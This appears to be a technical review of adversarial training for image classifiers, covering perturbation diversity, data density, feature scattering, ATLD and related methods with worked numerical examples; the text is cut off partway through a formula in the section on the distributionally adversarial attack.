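# Perturbation diversity and data-density coverage in adversarial training

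## Adversarial training, perturbation diversity and data density

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An algorithm slightly alters each training input to increase the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns to give the altered input its correct label. The method addresses a weakness that researchers described around 2013 in image-recognition networks, where changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a well-known example in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a faint pattern is added.

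Such a pattern is an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation budget, ε, limits its size, usually for each pixel separately. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, the common budget is 8/255, which means an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

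Most adversarial training methods perturb each training input separately. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) object that this neglects the relations between samples. They propose perturbing a whole batch of images together, which they say promotes "data diversity". In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial training protects inputs close to the training samples but fails where those samples are sparse. These claims depend on the terms "diversity" and "density", which researchers use in several senses.

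### The objective and the search for a perturbation

Adversarial training sets up a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th of $n$ training inputs, a list of pixel values, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The network $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. The perturbation $\delta_i$ has the same length as $x_i$, and $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is its largest entry in absolute value, so the constraint means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. The loss $\ell$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation searches for the $\delta_i$ that gives the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting perturbed inputs.

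Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network at an acceptable cost, so training relies on an approximate search. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats the step

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),y\big)\Big)$$

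The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 or −1. The step size is α, and clipping moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest limit.

In a small example, an image has two pixels with values 100 and 50, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The current perturbation is (7, −3), and the gradient at the perturbed image (107, 47) is (0.4, −0.02). The gradient's signs are +1 and −1, so the step changes the perturbation to (9, −5). Nine exceeds the budget, so clipping reduces it to 8, which makes the new perturbation (8, −5) and the perturbed image (108, 45). After perhaps ten such steps, training uses the final perturbed image to update the weights.

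The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size ε. Starting from the clean image with the gradient above, it would give (8, −8). Each step needs another pass through the network, so a single-step search takes less computation. *SORA* (2026) still describes the computation needed for robust training as a major barrier to its adoption, and adds that many fast methods require a large, hidden amount of tuning. This tuning is often a response to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks during single-step training.

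Each $\delta_i$ appears in only one term of the objective's sum, so other training samples affect it only through the shared weights. A coupled perturbation, by contrast, depends directly on other training samples as well as on its own input.

### Label leaking, gradient masking and robust overfitting

Claims about new training methods usually rest on robust accuracy, which can be wrong or make a method look better than it is for reasons unrelated to perturbation diversity.

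Label leaking occurs when an adversarially trained network classifies adversarial images more accurately than clean ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on FGSM perturbations of ImageNet. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean test images, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of those altered by FGSM. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label in one predictable step, so the perturbation carries information about the label that a network can learn to decode. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that this was presumably because the output of those attacks is "more diverse and less predictable", but they did not measure its diversity. The effect also disappeared in their experiments when the attack did not use the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with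 a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking in that case too and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step perturbations.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients point attacks in unhelpful directions, so that the model looks more robust than it is. Single-step adversarial training can cause it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explain that a network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved near each data point that a single gradient step yields only a weak perturbation. They compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for an adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained network misclassified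 26.6% of test images when the perturbations were computed on itself and 36.3% when they were computed on an undefended network.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking, since an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this sign along with others, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and random sampling that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one in part. They concluded that PGD adversarial training did not rely on gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still calls gradient masking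 one of the most common reasons why a defence appears effective and later fails.

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on test data while it continues to rise on training data, so results depend on when training stops. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the drop was 22.8 percentage points. Keeping the best checkpoint brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, a method whose reported result had been considered a substantial advance. A new method evaluated at its best checkpoint can therefore appear about eight points better than a CIFAR-10 baseline trained to the end, even if the method itself is no better.

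### The meanings of diversity

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues write that data diversity can be increased by collecting more images, generating images with another model, pasting part of one image into another, or starting the search for a perturbation from a different point. Tramèr and colleagues use "diversity" to mean the inclusion of perturbations they computed on several other networks. A result about one of these methods may not apply to the others.

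Within-input diversity is how much several perturbations of the same input differ from each other. Random starting points can raise it if the searches end in different places. Across-input diversity is how much the perturbations of different inputs differ, in direction or in effect. Perturbations can differ in direction but have the same effect, as when two quite different patterns push two images into the same wrong class. The variety of the data itself depends on which inputs are in the training set before any perturbation.

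An example with two training images shows how these quantities differ. Image A is a uniform grey of brightness 100, and image B is a uniform grey of brightness 200. The perturbation budget is 8. Training passes over both images twice, each time shifting the brightness of the whole image up or down by 8. A third grey image, C, has brightness 150 and is equally valid, but the training set includes it only in the last row of the table.

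| Shifts during training | Difference between the two shifts of one image | Difference between images in the same pass | Distance from C to the nearest perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: +8 in both passes | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| A: +8 in both passes; B: −8 in both | 0 | 16 | 42 |
| A and B: +8 in the first pass, −8 in the second | 16 | 0 | 42 |
| C joins the training set; all three: +8 in both passes | 0 | 0 | 8 |

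In the second row, only across-input diversity increases, and in the third, only within-input diversity increases. Neither change brings training closer to C, but adding C to the data does, without changing how varied the perturbations are.

Perturbations can also be varied without being strong. Random noise differs from image to image and from pass to pass, but it rarely moves an image in a direction that makes a classifier fail. Kurakin and colleagues trained one ImageNet network on images with noise that moved every pixel up or down at random. Under FGSM with a budget of 16/255, it classified 32.7% of images correctly, compared with 36.7% for a network with no adversarial training. If diversity helps, it has to be diversity among perturbations that raise the loss.

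### Measuring data density

Data density is how closely training samples are packed around a point. This definition is incomplete without a space and a measure, because two images can be close together in one space and far apart in another.

Raw pixel space is an obvious but poor choice for measuring the distance between images. If a row of alternating black and white pixels is shifted sideways by one, every pixel changes, though a person would see the same stripes. Real photographs behave in a similar way. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a test that cut a 28 by 28 pixel window out of each image, then moved the window one pixel down and one to the right. The images looked almost the same, but the shift was enough to give an image a different nearest neighbour by Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

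Kernel density estimation estimates the density directly by placing a small smooth bump on every sample and adding the bumps up, so that crowded regions receive high values. This works well in one or two dimensions, but with many dimensions, such as the 3,072 colour values of a full CIFAR-10 image, the samples are so thinly spread that most points lie far from every bump, and the estimate depends heavily on the width chosen for the bumps. The same 2015 note reports that the estimate was far from the true value even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels and a very large number of samples. In a ranking of models of handwritten digits, the method scored samples from the true distribution below samples from a simple clustering model. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) also warns that such estimates fall short in high dimensions.

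A third approach passes the images through a neural network and compares its internal features, the lists of numbers that it computes shortly before its final answer. Features respond less than pixels do to small shifts and more to what the picture contains. Zhang and colleagues average the distance from a test input $x$ to its $k$ nearest training inputs:

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\|h(x)-h(x_{(j)})\big\|_2$$

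The function $h$ returns the features, $x_{(j)}$ is the j-th closest training input in feature space, and $k$ is 5 in the main experiments. A large value means the neighbourhood is sparse. The authors chose this measure after kernel density estimation had also worked poorly on the features, which still have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They found the choice of $k$ made little difference.

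The choice of network can matter much more. The authors also estimated the divergence between the training and test images of whole data sets, which grows as the two distributions differ more. They first projected the features into a low-dimensional space to make kernel density estimation usable, and they describe the result as only a rough characterisation. For the same CIFAR images, the divergence was 0.571 with features from an adversarially trained network and 0.143 with features from an ordinarily trained one, a fourfold difference. Both networks ranked CIFAR as more divergent than MNIST (handwritten digits), and MNIST as more divergent than Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The average distance from test to training images, in a form comparable across data sets, reversed the order of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

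Measuring distance in the features of the network under attack also risks circularity. An image may look isolated partly because that network represents it badly, and the same defect may make it easy to attack. A link between distance and vulnerability is more convincing when it also appears in the features of a separate network.

### Two separate questions

Coverage is the share of the true data distribution that lies close enough to a perturbed training sample for that sample to protect it. A blind spot is a valid input in a sparse region of the training data that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies after a small perturbation, despite adversarial training. With these definitions, experiments can test the two claims by checking whether coupled perturbations vary more than ordinary ones and make models more robust, and whether adversarial training leaves sparse regions of the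 data unprotected.

If models trained on varied perturbations withstand attacks better, that doesn't show that the gaps between training samples were the weakness. Zhang and Wang come close to saying that their perturbations fill these gaps when they describe their method as expanding the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface on which natural images are supposed to lie. But their perturbed images stay within the same kind of budget around each training image that PGD uses. In the grey-image example, no perturbed version of A or B gets nearer to C than 42. A gain in robust accuracy may have causes that don't involve sparse regions, such as better protection where samples are already dense or less label leaking. It may also be an artefact of gradient masking or of a baseline that trained for too long.

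The distance of 42 also does not prove that C is exposed. A network trained on A and B may behave smoothly between them, in which case C is safe even with no perturbed sample nearby. How far protection extends beyond the perturbation budget depends on how the network generalises. Testing this requires attacking inputs at measured distances from the training data, or changing which regions the data fill and retraining.

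## Perturbing a batch as a whole

Zhang and Wang's feature scattering, like adversarial training with PGD, trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels. PGD perturbs each image to raise its own classification loss, whereas feature scattering looks for perturbations that move the features of a whole batch as far as possible from those of the clean batch.

Perturbing the batch as a whole is meant to avoid a geometric problem with attacks that use the label. Such an attack pushes each image towards the decision boundary, the surface where the network's prediction changes. Because many images are easy to attack in the same directions, Zhang and Wang expect the perturbed images to crowd together and the set of training images to tilt or shrink. They illustrate this with two-dimensional toy data and otherwise rely on earlier work about the geometry of adversarial examples. *Feature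 Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) adds a partial mathematical argument. It averages each image's features into one number and argues that an attack will, with high probability, reduce the variance of that number across images. With a large enough perturbation budget and enough steps, all examples would shrink to the same point, though the paper notes that this never happens under realistic budgets. A single average per image also captures little of how the features spread in other directions.

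### One training step of feature scattering

The algorithm first moves every image $x_i$ in a batch of $n$ to a random point $x'_i$ within its budget. It passes both versions through the network and keeps the features $h_\theta$, which Zhang and Wang take just before the softmax, the final operation that turns scores into probabilities. For every pair of a clean image $i$ and a perturbed image $j$, it then computes a cost from the angle between their features:

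$$C_{ij}=1-\frac{h_\theta(x_i)\cdot h_\theta(x'_j)}{\|h_\theta(x_i)\|_2\,\|h_\theta(x'_j)\|_2}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, so the cost depends only on the angle between the feature vectors, not their lengths. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite.

The next step matches the clean set with the perturbed set. With equal weights, each clean image supplies $1/n$ of a total mass of 1, and each perturbed image receives $1/n$. The transport matrix $T$ records how much goes from each clean image to each perturbed one. The optimal transport distance is the cost of the cheapest matching:

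$$\mathcal{D}_\theta=\min_{T}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Every entry of $T$ is at least 0, and every row and column adds up to $1/n$. A clean image's share may go entirely to its own perturbed version or to another image's, or it may be split among several.

Finding the exact minimum for every batch would be slow, so the method uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, an approximate solver that slightly favours spread-out matchings. It starts from a matrix with entries $\exp(-C_{ij}/0.01)$ and rescales the rows and columns in turn until they have the right sums. The constant 0.01, the value used in the experiments, makes the matching nearly all-or-nothing unless the costs are close. For example, if a batch has two images, and exchanging partners has a cost of 0.2 per image while keeping them has a cost of 0.4, the exchange receives all but about two billionths of the mass. If the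 two costs differ by only 0.01, the lower-cost matching receives 73%.

The perturbed images then take one step that increases the distance, with clipping as in PGD:

$$x'_j\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x'_j+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'_j}\mathcal{D}_\theta\big),\qquad \nabla_{x'_j}\mathcal{D}_\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_{ij}\,\nabla_{x'_j}C_{ij}$$

The second formula, which holds when $T$ is exactly optimal, shows that the features of perturbed image $j$ turn away from the features of the clean images that $T$ matches with it. If $T$ matches every image with itself, only one term remains in the sum, and no other image affects the step. The perturbations are therefore coupled only when some images exchange partners. Images of the same class are the most likely to do so, because training turns their features in similar directions. When Zhang and Wang fixed the matching so that each image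 was matched with itself, robust accuracy under their attacks fell well below that of the full method, which suggests that exchanges occur during training.

Feature scattering needs a random start because the two sets coincide at the clean images, where the distance is at its minimum of 0 and the gradient is zero, so it gives no direction. FGSM can start from the clean image because the classification loss normally has a nonzero gradient there. In feature scattering, the direction of the step depends on the random start, and part of the start remains in the final perturbation. With a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at −5 and moves up by 8 ends at +3, while one that starts at +2 ends at the limit of +8. Ten PGD steps of size 2 can move a pixel from one limit to the other, so the result depends less on the start. Feature scattering can therefore produce within-input diversity, meaning clearly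 different perturbations of one image on different passes, even when no images exchange partners in the coupling.

In the last step, the network updates its weights to lower the ordinary classification loss on the perturbed images, using their true labels. Training also uses label smoothing of 0.5, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

Feature scattering may still leak labels, though less directly, even if the transport distance contains none, which is why Zhang and Wang argue that it avoids leaking. The features come from a network trained on the labels, and just before the softmax they amount to class scores. Turning an image's features away from their clean direction will often lower the score of the class the network already predicts, which is the true class for a correctly classified training image. Feature scattering also takes a single step,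 which *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* treated as the source of leaking without true labels.

### Bilevel optimisation and the coupled regulariser

Written as one problem, feature scattering is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^{*}),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_1^{*},\dots,x_n^{*})=\arg\max_{\|x'_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{D}_\theta$$

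This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem is a constraint in another and the two may have different objectives. Standard adversarial training is the special case in which both levels use the classification loss. Zhang and Wang note that their method would reduce to standard adversarial training if $\mathcal{D}_\theta$ were a sum of separate classification losses.

A low training loss therefore tells us less in feature scattering than in the min-max problem. In the min-max problem, a low loss after a good inner search means that no perturbation within the budget greatly raises the loss on the training images. In feature scattering, it means only that the network can classify images whose features have moved far from those of the clean batch. Another perturbation within the same budget may cause a much higher classification loss.

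Choosing perturbations with a different loss from the one the weights minimise also affects the weight updates. In the min-max problem, Danskin's theorem lets training treat the worst perturbation as fixed when computing the gradient for the weights. The theorem requires the perturbation to maximise the same loss that the weights minimise. In a general bilevel problem, changing the weights also moves the perturbed images, which changes the loss. The feature scattering algorithm still holds the images fixed, so its updates do not follow the exact gradient of the bilevel objective.

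Zhang and Wang also argue that their training is equivalent to ordinary training with an extra penalty, or regulariser:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,R_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

They say that $R_\theta$ couples all the inputs, so it does not split into a separate term for each image. A small perturbation $\delta_i$ changes the loss by roughly $\delta_i\cdot\nabla_x\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the clean image. With FGSM, the penalty for image $i$ is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which involves no other image. In feature scattering, $\delta_i$ depends on the transport matrix and through it on the rest of the batch, so the penalty does too.

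Training on images altered in any way, even by random noise, equals ordinary training plus a penalty, because one can define the penalty as the difference between the two losses. The coupling distinguishes feature scattering, and it disappears when every image keeps its own partner. The approximate FGSM penalty is never negative, but the feature scattering penalty can be. For a two-pixel image with a loss gradient of (0.04, −0.03) and a budget of 8, FGSM shifts the pixels by (8, −8), which raises the loss by about 0.56. If the transport distance instead calls for a shift of (−8, −8), the loss falls by about 0.08, and the network trains on an image that is slightly easier than the original. The paper's argument establishes that images can influence one another's penalties, but not that this influence makes the network more robust.

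### What the transport distance measures

Suppose two images have clean features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and perturbations move these to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). All four vectors have length 1. If each clean image is matched to its own perturbed version, the average cosine distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Matching each to the other's perturbed version reduces the average to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the optimal transport distance is 0.2. This distance is small even though both images have moved a long way, because each has moved towards the other's original position.

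A third feature lets the images move in a direction that neither clean image uses. Let the clean features be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the perturbed ones (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Matching each image to its own perturbed version again costs 0.4, but exchanging partners now costs 1, so the transport distance is 0.4. It is still 0.4 if the second image moves to (0, 0.6, −0.8) instead. The table adds two more cases and gives the cosine similarity between the two images' shifts.

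| First image moves to | Second image moves to | Cost of matching each to itself | Optimal transport distance | Similarity of the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

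In the second row, the images trade places completely. If they belong to different classes, the network would probably misclassify both, yet the transport distance is 0. When the two images turn towards each other at the same rate, the distance rises to about 0.29 at 45 degrees, halfway through the swap, and then falls. Past halfway, a step that increases the distance turns them back towards 45 degrees.

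The third and fourth rows have the same distance, although the shifts are similar in one and nearly opposite in the other. The objective does not itself favour shifts in different directions, because it compares perturbed features only with clean features, not with each other. The distance is highest in the last row, where both images end up with identical features.

A large transport distance therefore means that the perturbed features lie where the clean batch has none. This fits Zhang and Wang's description of expanding the data manifold better than it fits their claim about diversity. The structure of the data also may not survive, because the objective does not penalise merging two images. In a real network, the perturbation budget and the weights limit where features can go, so some of these outcomes may be impossible. Feature scattering may still produce more varied perturbations than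 PGD, but the objective does not favour variety, so the variety would have to come from something else, such as the random starts or a weaker pull towards the decision boundary.

### A discriminator trained on the whole data set

In *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticize feature scattering for considering only the current batch and only partly preserving the shape of the data. They illustrate the second point with two-dimensional toy data. Their own method, adversarial training with latent distribution (ATLD), uses the latent distribution, which is the distribution of the features that a network computes from a set of images. ATLD looks for perturbations that make the latent distribution of the perturbed images differ as much as possible from that of all the clean images.

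Kaizhu Huang, a co-author, had worked on a forerunner, *Manifold Adversarial Learning* (2018). There, adversarial noise roughens the distribution of features, and the network learns to smooth it by reducing the divergence between the features of original and perturbed examples. Qian and colleagues class it among methods that use only local information.

The ideal ATLD objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^{adv}),y)\big]+\mathrm{Div}\big(P_\theta^{*}\,\|\,Q_\theta\big),\qquad P_\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{P_\theta}\ \mathrm{Div}\big(P_\theta\,\|\,Q_\theta\big)$$

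$Q_\theta$ is the distribution of the clean features, and $P_\theta$ is any distribution of features that perturbations within the budget can produce. The divergence Div is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they separate. There is no practical way to compute it exactly for a network's features, so a second network, the discriminator, estimates it. The discriminator receives the features of an image and outputs $d_W$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the image is a perturbed one. The working objective becomes

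$$\min_\theta\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^{adv}),y_i\big)+\max_W\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log d_W\big(h_\theta(x_i^{adv})\big)+\log\big(1-d_W(h_\theta(x_i))\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_i^{adv}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \log d_W\big(h_\theta(x')\big)$$

$N$ is the size of the training set and $W$ stands for the discriminator's weights. The paper prints the last term of the first line as $1-\log d_W$, but the form above matches the usual estimator of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the authors say they approximate. Both forms give the same perturbations because the clean term does not depend on $x'$. If the discriminator cannot tell the two kinds of features apart, its best output is 0.5 for every image, and the bracket equals −1.39. If it separates them perfectly, the bracket approaches 0.

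In each training iteration, every image takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the discriminator's output:

$$x_i^{adv}=x_i+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\log d_W\big(h_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The discriminator then learns to separate the clean features from the perturbed ones. The classifier learns to label the perturbed images correctly and to make their features harder to separate from clean ones. Feature scattering lacks this second task, as its weight update does not directly reduce the transport distance. In ATLD, the divergence term has a min-max form, because the perturbations raise it while the classifier lowers it. The overall problem is still bilevel, because the perturbations do not maximise the classification loss.

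Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a discriminator can be a poor measure of divergence. It cannot estimate the divergence exactly in the first training steps, and it may respond to only some of the several clusters formed by the features of a ten-class data set. Two distributions may also differ even when the discriminator cannot separate them. The final version therefore gives the discriminator extra outputs that predict the class of each image, clean or perturbed. Qian and colleagues still call the perturbations unsupervised because the perturbation step uses only the clean-or-perturbed output, and they say that the class labels are optional. But when training uses the labels, they shape the discriminator's weights and can influence the perturbations indirectly.

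ATLD's objective does not favour different directions either. If the discriminator were a single linear layer, the same direction would raise its output fastest for every image's features. In the three-feature example, the discriminator can separate clean from perturbed images once both have moved upwards, and moving one downwards instead gives no benefit.

The exact Jensen–Shannon divergence between two finite sets of features with no point in common is always at its maximum, however close the sets are. Zhang and Wang chose optimal transport partly because divergences like this give no useful gradient in that case. A discriminator does provide a gradient, because its output varies smoothly, but the direction of the perturbation then depends on how that particular network has learned to separate the two sets.

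ATLD also perturbs images at test time. Before the classifier answers, a procedure called inference with manifold transformation shifts the input in the direction that lowers the discriminator's output:

$$x^{t}=x-\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\log d_W\big(h_\theta(x)\big)$$

The shift is meant to move an attacked image back towards the clean images, which the authors expect to lie further from the decision boundary. The full shift reduced accuracy on clean images, so a variant called ATLD+ halves it when the discriminator's output is uncertain (between 0.3 and 0.7). With a budget of 8, ATLD+ shifts an image's pixels by 8 if the output is 0.9 and by 4 if it is 0.5. If the attacker has already used the full budget, a pixel in the image that reaches the classifier may differ from the original by 16.

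This step makes ATLD's robust accuracy harder to interpret, because it depends on both the trained classifier and a correction applied before it. An attack that leaves out the correction does not test the full system that produces the predictions.

### Batch against data set

Feature scattering uses the features of other images, but only those in the same batch. If a batch holds 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, any two images share a batch in about 0.2% of passes through the data. Over the 200 passes that Zhang and Wang used, about two thirds of all pairs would never share a batch. An image's closest neighbours in the data set will therefore usually be absent from the batch when the algorithm perturbs it. As a result, the matching can reflect broad structure, such as the grouping of classes, much better than fine local structure.

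ATLD uses information from the whole data set, but only through the discriminator's weights, which summarise the clean and perturbed features of earlier batches. This summary can cover images that never shared a batch, but it loses detail and lags behind the classifier, whose features change with every update.

In feature scattering, replacing one image in the batch can change the transport matrix and therefore the perturbations of the other images. In ATLD, the formula for an image's perturbation contains no other image once the weights are fixed. Other samples affect the perturbation only through the weights of two networks, whereas in PGD they affect it through the weights of one. By the strict definition, feature scattering produces coupled perturbations when the matching between images changes, and ATLD does not produce them, although the ATLD paper presents it as the more global method.

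ATLD is faster per pass because it needs neither a transport solver nor several attack steps. On one graphics card, Qian and colleagues measured 21 minutes 37 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 25 minutes 14 seconds for feature scattering and 28 minutes 53 seconds for seven-step PGD training. But they trained ATLD for 400 passes, while Zhang and Wang trained feature scattering for 200 and their PGD baseline for 100. At the measured speeds, the full runs would take about 144 hours for ATLD, 84 for feature scattering and 48 for PGD.

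### Later methods

*Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020) extends feature scattering by combining it with label-guided attacks. The paper applies this method to a network that identifies 251 speakers from recordings. The method searches for perturbations that increase the sum of the classification loss, the transport distance, and a margin loss based on the gap between the correct speaker's score and the highest score among the other speakers.

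When every method used ten search steps in training, feature scattering alone reached 53.2% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 75.6% for PGD training and 78.8% for the combination. Pal and colleagues suggest that feature scattering falls short because it moves a recording towards some unknown class and cannot directly widen the margin between classes. It was the weakest of the three losses on its own, but the best pair of losses included it under both attacks in their comparison of components, so it seems to contribute something the other losses lack. They describe the combined perturbations as diverse, but their results are accuracies, which do not measure how much the perturbations differ. They also say these perturbations find a model's "blind-spots", by which they mean any weakness rather than inputs in sparse regions.

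Optimal transport has a different role in the work of Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. Feature scattering tries to make the transport distance between features large. Here the attacker pays for distance in the input space, and for each image $x_i$ the search maximises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(z),y_i\big)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|_2^2$$

The constant λ sets the penalty for moving points. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that searching separately for each point's perturbation can make this penalty larger than necessary. In their two-dimensional example, points at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), and the squared distances add up to 36.6. If the points exchanged destinations, the sum would be 28.0, and the set of perturbed points would be the same. They prove that no such exchange can reduce the sum for an optimal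 attack.

Their remedy, multi-start particle ascent, shares search results across the samples in a batch. For each sample, the algorithm evaluates that sample's objective at every perturbed point in the batch, moves the sample to the point with the highest value, and continues the ascent from there. It repeats this for several rounds and ends with a final reassignment. The paper also proves that the result approaches the best possible attack as the batch grows, provided that the data have positive density everywhere. These perturbations are coupled in the strict sense, but the coupling is not designed to increase variety, and it can reduce variety by moving several samples to the same point. For photographs, such jumps should be rare unless λ is small, because an image that jumps to another's destination incurs a penalty for most of the distance between the two images.

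On CIFAR-10, networks trained with this method kept 54.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard robustness test that combines four fixed attacks, with perturbations limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5. Networks trained on the same objective with separate searches kept 48.9%. Training with the shared search took 2.7 times as long, so additional searching may explain part of the gain.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also trained a single network to produce the perturbations for all images, which shares information across the data set much as ATLD's discriminator does. An unconstrained network reached only 44.3%, below the separate searches, while one whose structure rules out wasteful exchanges reached 57.7%. Sharing information between samples was therefore not enough to improve robustness in this experiment, and the network's structure made a large difference.

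Other methods perturb each sample separately and connect the samples when the network learns from them. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) aligns clean and adversarial features by training the network to reduce the transport cost between them, measured with a Sinkhorn-based divergence. *SemRoDe* (2024) describes a similar distance between the base and adversarial representations of texts. *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* (2022) draws perturbed examples from a separate distribution around each original example and adds a global term that involves all the originals together.

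In Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, the perturbations are those of ordinary PGD. The link comes afterwards, when the algorithm finds the sample of another class whose features $z^{*}$ are nearest to the features $z$ of the perturbed image and replaces $z$ with

$$\tilde z=z-\lambda\,\frac{z\cdot z^{*}}{\|z\|^2}\,z$$

The paper describes this as removing the part of $z$ that points towards the neighbour. As printed, however, the formula subtracts a multiple of $z$ itself, which can change the vector's length but does not turn it away from the neighbour. With λ = 1, $z$ = (3, 1) and $z^{*}$ = (1, 2), the result is (1.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as $z$. Removing the component along the neighbour would give (2, −1). The method uses relations between samples, but it provides no evidence about coupled perturbations.

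*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) connects samples only through their weights in the training loss. It generates one perturbation per image and weights each perturbed image in proportion to $\exp(-\beta\ell)$, with the weights in a batch summing to 1. With β = 1 and a batch of two, an image with a loss of 0.5 receives 88% of the weight and one with a loss of 2.5 receives 12%. The paper presents this as protection against outliers and mislabelled data. However, the weights depend only on the loss, so a valid image from a sparse region would also receive less weight if its loss were high.

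## Kernels, interpolation and Voronoi cells as links between samples

Feature scattering and ATLD compare the features of a whole set of perturbed images with those of a clean set. Other methods link images more directly. The distributionally adversarial attack adds the loss gradients of similar images to an image's own gradient. Adversarial interpolation training moves an image towards the features of a partner image, and Voronoi constraints limit how far each image can move according to its distance from images of other classes.

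### The distributionally adversarial attack

PGD searches for each perturbation separately, which Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, see as a limitation. They treat an attack as a search for a harmful distribution of perturbed data. Because nobody can compute with the full distribution, they represent it by $M$ test images that move together. At each step, image $i$ moves by

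$$x_i\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big\{\nabla\ell_i+\frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[K_{ij}\,\nabla\ell_j+\nabla_{x_j}K_{ij}\big]\Big\}\Big),\qquad K_{ij}=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|_2^2}{h}\Big)$$

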